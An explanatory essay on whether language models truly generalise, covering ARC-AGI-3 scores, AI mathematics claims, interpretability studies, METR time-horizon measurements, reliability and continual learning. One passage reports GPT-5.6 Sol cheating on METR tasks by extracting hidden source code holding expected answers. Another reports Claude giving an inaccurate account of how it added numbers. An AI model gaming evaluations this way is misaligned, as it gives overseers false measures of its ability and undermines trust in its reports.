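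This doesn't mean the model had seen the private tasks. But a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning. A private puzzle may then be a very familiar kind of puzzle with new details.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones.

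The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the other games in the test. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones, which gives a model less chance to prepare.

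At launch, the best language model scored 0.50%. Wasted moves lower the score, so it isn't the percentage of games the model finished. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

OpenAI thought the harness was partly to blame. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could still read its brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

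### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, as in OpenAI's July experiment.

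Both features manage memory, and neither includes instructions on how to play. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning-effort settings, even with extra reasoning turned off. On the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it treats every model the same way. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes.

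Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that two Stanford researchers suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions and reporting the best result, because a draft of its announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. The two numbers match Astra's scores at the "max" and "high" settings in ARC Prize's results, so OpenAI may just have chosen the higher one. The choice made little difference, since the lowest of the six scores was 96.7%.

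Astra's notes suggest how it succeeded. It invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game, such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In a separate trial where it could run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then compared its predictions with what happened. A system that only retrieved stored solutions could not have done this for a game it had never seen.

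It is less clear whether Astra had seen similar games. OpenAI had five months between the test's launch and Astra's release, and it could have trained the model on many invented games. There is no evidence that it did, but the published results do not rule it out. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have a fixed format, predictable rules and a definite end, and many problems outside games have none of these.

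### What the human scores mean

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of its games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The table lists the main human results on the three tests.

| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97% and 98% | Scores of the two people who first tried the private tasks |
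| ARC-AGI-1 | 83.8% | Average accuracy on a selection of 40 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | Average accuracy on all 400 public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Share of tasks that at least two people solved |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 75% | Average success rate per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% | Share of attempts at individual test grids that succeeded |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Share of games that at least two people finished |
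| ARC-AGI-3 | 42% | Share of attempts at the public games that reached the end |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 48% | OpenAI's estimate of an average tester's score, which also counts wasted moves |

The 64.2% comes from *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on every public task because the earlier figure was based on so few. For the games, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public, of which 145 succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. The 100% therefore describes what at least one person in a group of about ten can do, not what a typical person can.

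The people in these tests could probably have done better with more time and a stronger reason to continue. They were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and many gave up within minutes. Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817, or about $340 a game.

ARC Prize also found that Astra, at its "max" setting with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The result is more impressive because the baseline is the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. However, the measure doesn't count reasoning between moves, and a computer can consider a great many moves before it makes one. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes another agent, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically needed 77% as many actions as the baseline on those levels. Such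 systems seem to find it harder to work out the rules than to play efficiently once they know them.

### New mathematics

Research mathematics seems to offer an even better test, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has written. FrontierMath Tier 4 comes close to such a test. Mathematicians wrote its research-level problems for Epoch AI, a research organisation, and gave each an answer that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on a version that Epoch corrected in June 2026. This score calls for caution because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and answers, and because the people who wrote the problems already knew how to solve them.

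Open problems avoid the second difficulty, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding the solutions in published papers.

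Researchers at Google DeepMind soon tried a more systematic approach, having a system based on Gemini attempt 700 of the Erdős problems that the website listed as open. Experts checked the promising answers. The system settled 13 of the problems. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and its solutions to the other five seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, not because they were very hard. They also warned that a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone recognising the source.

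Models have since taken on better-known problems. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network that can't be split by removing a single connection has a collection of loops that together use every connection exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the 1970s, so it hadn't stayed open for lack of attention.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI accepts that results without one could contain errors, and experts may need months to check a long proof. Even a computer-checked proof may solve a slightly different problem from the one intended, or repeat an already published idea. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much new mathematics they contain.

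The mathematician Terence Tao suggested in December 2025 that such systems have "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence, meaning that they can solve many kinds of hard problem by improvised methods, which may rely on brute force or on tricks from their training data. He compared the effect to a magic trick that becomes less amazing once the audience learns how it works. He has also warned that people publicise the successes and seldom report the failures. His remarks on cleverness predate the results of 2026, but a correct proof wouldn't refute them, because he accepted that the systems solve hard problems and was describing how they do it.

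### Which claim about recombination survives

The claim that models "only recombine their training data" is false if it means that they can only repeat stored answers, though it can mean other things. Astra finished private games that it had to figure out as it played, and models have proved theorems that had no known proof.

A stronger version is that models can solve new problems only of the kinds their developers trained them on. *ARC-AGI-3* supported this in April 2026, arguing that reasoning models work well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and where training could mark their answers exactly right or wrong, and that people don't have this limitation. Astra's success on the same foundation's test five months later counts strongly against this version. That evidence would be decisive if OpenAI published enough about the training to show that it included no similar games.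 Results in mathematics can't settle the matter, because companies train their models heavily on mathematics and computers can check the answers.

The evidence here is consistent with the claim that models build their solutions from ideas and methods they learned in training. Marcus and his co-authors say this about the early Erdős proofs, and it may be true of later ones too. But most human mathematicians also combine known methods, and they still solve new problems. To show that models lack something people have, critics would need to define what counts as a new idea and show that people have such ideas and models don't.

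Models may also remain worse than people at finding rules in data of an unfamiliar kind. Hector Zenil and colleagues at King's College London first published a test of this, called SuperARC, in 2025. In the test, models continue sequences of digits and write programs that produce them. A program for 0101010101 could write 01 five times, which captures the rule, or just list the ten digits. The models did poorly as the sequences became more complex, and often wrote programs that only listed the digits. Newer models weren't always better than older ones.

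Zenil's group reported that its own method did better on short sequences, but the group had based both the method and the test on the same mathematical theory. The models tested were also released long before Astra, and the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary people, many of whom would struggle with the harder sequences. SuperARC is therefore evidence that the language models of early 2025 were weak at this kind of abstraction, but it doesn't show that all language models must be.

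## What researchers find inside the models

Solving new problems shows what a model can do, but Block's argument was about how a system does it, since his imaginary machine converses well by looking everything up. The direct way to check is to look inside. (This wouldn't move Searle, who thought that running a program could never be enough for understanding.)

Developers can read every weight in their models and every number the models compute, but they usually don't know what procedure a model is using. *Understanding Large Language Models* follows the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Engineers understand the hardware and chose the training task, but training produced the procedure without anyone designing it.

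### How to read a network

As a transformer processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations.

A probe is a simple formula for predicting some fact from the activations. Suppose there are only three activations, and researchers want to know whether they contain information about whether a text is in French. They fit a probe to many examples, which gives the activations weights of 1, 2 and −1. If a text produces activations of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, multiplying each by its weight and adding the results gives 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3. A total below zero means "not French". If the probe is usually right about new texts, the activations contain the information.

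An intervention changes the activations and lets the network keep running. Adding a tenth of each probe weight to the matching activation gives 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, which raises the probe's total to 0.3. If the network then continues in French, the information the probe found affects the output. If the output doesn't change, the probe may have found something that the network doesn't use.

Tracing follows a computation from the prompt to the answer. A single activation usually helps represent many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the activations as combinations of features, such as "the last digit is 5", with only a few active at once. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, then suppress some features in the original model to see whether its output changes as predicted.

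### A board inside a list of moves

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of the board game Othello, all played with random legal moves. They did not give the model the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which the lists don't include.

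Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves almost every time. It did so even in games that started with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training, so it can't just have been recalling games. The researchers' probes read the contents of the squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same network with random weights. When the researchers edited the activations to change a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even if no real game could have led to that board.

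*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with an imagined crow that has only heard players call out their moves in a game. The crow now calls out legal moves itself, and it has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the ongoing game. The grid would suggest that the crow was keeping track of the game. If moving a seed changed the crow's next call, that would show that it was using the grid.

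The first probes were themselves small neural networks, so they might have worked out the board position instead of finding it in the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by labelling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which let them find the board with much simpler probes, like the formula above. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that such probes also work on models trained on several versions of the game with different rules.

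A probe's score can still mislead. For example, the list of moves already shows which squares have discs, so a probe that finds the occupied squares proves very little. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, the score achievable from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the whole input. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, a probe that scores 0.6 has recovered half of what the model could have added, but if the floor is 0.6, the same score is no evidence that the model has added anything.

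Garg rechecked four well-known claims: that models represent geography, the Othello board, truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up, while others were largely explained by the text itself. Better evidence than any probe score comes from Li and colleagues, who changed a model's representation of the Othello board and found that its moves changed to fit the new position.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

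Othello-GPT has only 25 million weights and a very simple world to learn about. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study that traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model.

In one case, the prompt was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they also inserted "green", the line ended in "green". So although the model produces one token at a time, it can choose a later word in advance and write towards it.

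In another case, the model had to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the total ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in a different way.

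Neither case looks like retrieval of a stored answer. But the researchers said their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it worked. The second network also only approximates the original, so a diagram can leave out part of the original's computation.

### A shared workspace

In a later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a place where models keep intermediate results. For every token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how small changes in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to get a pattern of activations for each token. They could then use these patterns to list the words a model was ready to produce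 at any moment, whether or not it ever produced them.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was on the list in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

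The model can also use the same pattern for different purposes. When researchers replaced its pattern for "France" with the one for "China", it gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns a workspace, after a theory that information in the brain becomes conscious when many specialised systems can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They claim that models use the workspace for flexible reasoning and do more routine work elsewhere. When they suppressed the most active workspace patterns across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find an answer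 in a passage. With the patterns still suppressed, it did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out the steps, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

One of their experiments shows why interventions are needed. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" was among the active words whatever they asked it to do. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answers when they asked which language the passage was in and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A probe would have found the same information during all three tasks, though the model used it only to answer the two questions.

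Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). One of them, Nanda, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inside of language models. He and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. They reproduced several of the main findings, including the effect of swapping words across languages, but not the results on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda says the failures could be because of their own mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

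The replication also raised a problem with the two-step questions. To complete "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then look up its capital. But it might also reach "Paris" without the intermediate step, by combining general associations with France and with capitals. In Claude, swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the step came first. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and he still finds Anthropic's overall evidence convincing. However, the best evidence of hidden reasoning steps so far comes from Anthropic's research on its own models.

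The method finds only concepts whose name is a single token, and it finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model connects them. It therefore can't settle whether models think only by association, as Gottlieb and colleagues suggest they may. When researchers replace one country with another, the model gives the right new capital, which looks like following a rule. But a list of active words can't show whether the model has a structured thought for the rule to work on.

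### Orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict very accurately without learning the general law behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

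Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by describing their shapes. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

To find out which kind of knowledge the transformer had, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the forces on planets. They reasoned that a model already relying on something like Newton's law should need few examples to get the rest right, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got a different nonsensical formula each time. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison system that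 received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the transformer needed to know each planet's mass and had no good way to learn it. A heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same orbit around a sun. But not knowing the mass doesn't explain why none of the five formulas had the force falling with the square of the distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions.

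The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which are much larger and were trained on text that states Newton's law many times. That training doesn't establish whether they apply the law when they should.

Vafa and colleagues also tested transformers on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a small number of labelled games, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer previously trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71. When they trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Such networks seem to learn enough about the board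 to predict the next move, but not always the position of every disc.

### World models or local rules

People who think that language models understand things often cite Othello-GPT, because they believe that prediction can produce a world model. Skeptics often cite the orbit study. They believe that prediction mostly produces a large collection of local rules, each of which works in a narrow set of cases.

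Othello-GPT has some of both. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues looked at how it updates its representation of the board and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". It has many units that each respond to a particular pattern, rather than one procedure for flipping trapped discs anywhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also describes such units, but accepts that the model first updates a representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The two descriptions are compatible because a world model can be made of local rules.

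At the other extreme, Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a tiny transformer can learn a general method. They trained it to add numbers that start again from 0 after 112, as hours do after midnight, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones, but much later in training it got nearly all the new ones right. The researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotating around a circle.

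The two readings predict different failures. A model with a complete set of general rules should do about as well on strange cases as on ordinary ones. If it is wrong about one fact, such as the colour of a disc, it should make all the mistakes that follow from that fact and no others. A model that relies on local rules should do well where its training included enough examples, but fail abruptly on other cases that look just as easy to a person.

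Two versions of Othello-GPT behave in these two ways. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and others that compared a model trained on random games with one trained on real championship games. The researchers replaced a small fraction of each model's moves with other legal moves. The championship model then produced mostly invalid games, while the random-game model did much better. Championship games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model can predict them well with shortcuts that fail in other games, including random ones.

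Cao and colleagues found that even the model trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves, and that this probability rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. They could also tell from the model's activations whether a move was legal, though they haven't shown that the model uses this information.

Language models may therefore have world models for some subjects and not others. The same design can learn a general method for one subject and a patchwork of local rules for another, depending on how varied the training examples are. Local rules would produce failures like the one in Mitchell's kiwi problem, where an irrelevant remark about size misled models. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests something more general, but none of these studies examined Astra's internal workings.

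### Would human thought pass the same inspection?

Children sometimes do arithmetic by one method and describe another, which is what critics object to in Claude. In 1998, the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children started answering too fast to have done the calculation, so they must have noticed that the fives cancel out. But for a while, many of them still said that they had added and then subtracted.

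Adults do this too. In their commentary on Anthropic's study, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache mention choice blindness. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

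People also don't need Newton's laws to predict how things move. People can learn to catch a ball, but when psychologists asked university students in 1980 how a ball would move after being shot out of a curved tube, many wrongly thought it would keep curving instead of going straight. Someone who inspected the parts of these students' brains that guide catching probably wouldn't find F = ma. Even astronomers took nearly 80 years to get from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravity.

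If most people would fail an inspection, failing it can't show that a model lacks intelligence. A fairer test would be whether a model can put what it has learned to a new use, as people often do easily. Someone who can keep track of an Othello board in their head can also say which colour has more discs, without further training. Othello-GPT can't be asked because it knows no language, but the test with random labels is similar, and in that test a transformer's experience of the game gave it no advantage. Claude did better when Gurnee and colleagues changed its internal representation of "France" to "China", and it gave China's capital, language and continent. Across all the categories they tried, though, such swaps failed more often than they worked unless the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

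## Long tasks, reliability and learning from experience

Most of the tests described so far take minutes or hours, but people do jobs that last for years. Marcus and his co-authors think a generally intelligent system should manage long tasks without people correcting its work, and Sutton thinks it should keep learning from experience. Both abilities also matter for whether machines can surpass people, because designing a better machine takes a long series of experiments, many of which fail.

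### How METR measures task length

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, however long the model takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. They ran each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fitted a curve to the results. In one form, the curve is

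p/(1 − p) = (H/t)ᵏ

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right side is 1, so success and failure are equally likely.

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a k of about 0.58, which would give the model a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 39% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

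Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that there are no results at 95% or 99%. METR can't get them by extending the curve. Opus 4.5's curve reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That must be far too pessimistic, because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that even early-2025 models almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person up to four minutes. Eight runs also can't establish that a model is 99% reliable at a task, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing all eight.

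*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another problem with the curve. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow much more easily from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

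### The longest estimates

Horizons have still grown enormously. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but more recent estimates are closer to four months.

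METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, but it doesn't trust its longest estimates. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs many tasks that a model usually fails to make these estimates, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours.

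Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes, which gives the model credit for work it didn't do, or as failures, which may hide an ability to do the work honestly.

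In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's measurements, with much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

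### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other people, and that very few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. If those people were slower than typical experts, every horizon would be too long by about the same factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change.

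OpenAI has begun to publish results for its own researchers' work with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a series of actions. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them.

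In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's tasks imply lengths more than 30 times greater. Some of this gap comes from how METR timed its tasks, because a specialist who knows a project may be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate from rising. But the timing difference can't explain the whole gap, so real research tasks are probably harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

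In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test that gives agents up to eight hours for realistic tasks in 11 fields. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores show that agents can't yet do such work alone, but to compare them with people, we would need to know how many of the tasks a skilled person could finish in eight hours.

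### False statements and inconsistent answers

Models make false statements partly because of how developers grade them. Adam Kalai and three colleagues pointed out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a model 0.1 points on average. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and the model would score higher by answering "I don't know".

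OpenAI's figures from the same year show how much this can change. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. It gave nearly as many correct answers as the older model but only about a third as many wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, still usually guessed when it didn't have the right answer. On a difficult knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, it answered 53% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest. These models are about a year old and the questions were hard, so the figures aren't error rates for everyday use today.

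Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistent a model is. If a model always solves the same 80% of tasks, its users can learn what to trust it with. If it instead has an 80% chance of solving any task each time it tries, it will solve only about 17% of tasks eight times in a row. In early 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models and found that large recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they measured partly by consistency.

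People are unreliable too. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell told 24 people a false story that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and about a quarter came to remember it fully or partly. In another study, software developers estimated the same tasks on two different days, and their time estimates differed by 71% on average. So a system can make false statements and contradict itself and still be intelligent, as Chen and his co-authors argue.

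But models' errors differ from people's in some ways. People who can't remember where they read something will usually say so, whereas a model may invent a reference that looks real. People's mistakes are also easier to predict because, as Mitchell argues, their abilities are less uneven. If three people each independently miss a tenth of the faults in a report, only about one fault in a thousand will get past all three, whereas three copies of a model might all miss the same tenth.

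Models also break rules that they could have followed. In GDPx's tests of whether models follow instructions, they broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. An employee who broke rules that often would probably lose their job. These differences are good reasons to check a model's work in ways that a competent colleague's work wouldn't need. They are weaker evidence that the model isn't intelligent, because an intelligent system could also make unusual mistakes or ignore its instructions.

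### Why a model doesn't learn on the job

Companies usually keep a deployed model's weights fixed because changing them can damage what the model has already learned. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a single weight, which training has set to 2. If new examples require a weight of 3, training on those examples alone will make the model get all the old ones wrong. A large network has many more weights, but training it only on new material still tends to damage its old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

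Companies also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. Many users share the same weights, so a false or malicious lesson from one of them could affect everyone. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, after users fed it such material. A company would also need to keep repeating its safety tests if the model kept changing.

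A model can learn temporarily from the text it is processing. Some models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Someone who hears and reads 50,000 words a day would reach that total in 15 days, so a model needs another way to retain information during a job that lasts months. The harness can save notes and search them later, which works well for facts, decisions and instructions.

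Notes replace memory of events better than they replace practice. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after his brain surgery, got better over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. A language model with good notes is in almost the opposite position. It can look up what it did yesterday, but it is better at the task only if it managed to put what it learned into words or a program.

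Researchers have made progress with small models on continual learning, in which models retain what they learn from experience after training ends. In 2025, researchers at MIT published SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own study material about a passage and trains on it. The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. However, it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

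Later that year, Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing only the small part of a model's memory most relevant to the new facts. Its score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained the whole model. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which a model learns from its own answers to a task after seeing a demonstration. One model trained this way learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

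Some commercial systems already learn from use. In 2025, the programming tool Cursor used a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, and the company behind it retrained that model several times a day, rewarding suggestions that users accepted and penalising ones they rejected. This worked because the model has one narrow task and users respond within seconds. Together with the research, this example shows that networks like today's can keep learning after release, but not that a general model can learn a whole job over several months, as a new employee does.

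### How much of their makers' work models can do

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can do the work of the people who build them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

Leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years' progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.)

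METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November, it estimated that by October the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

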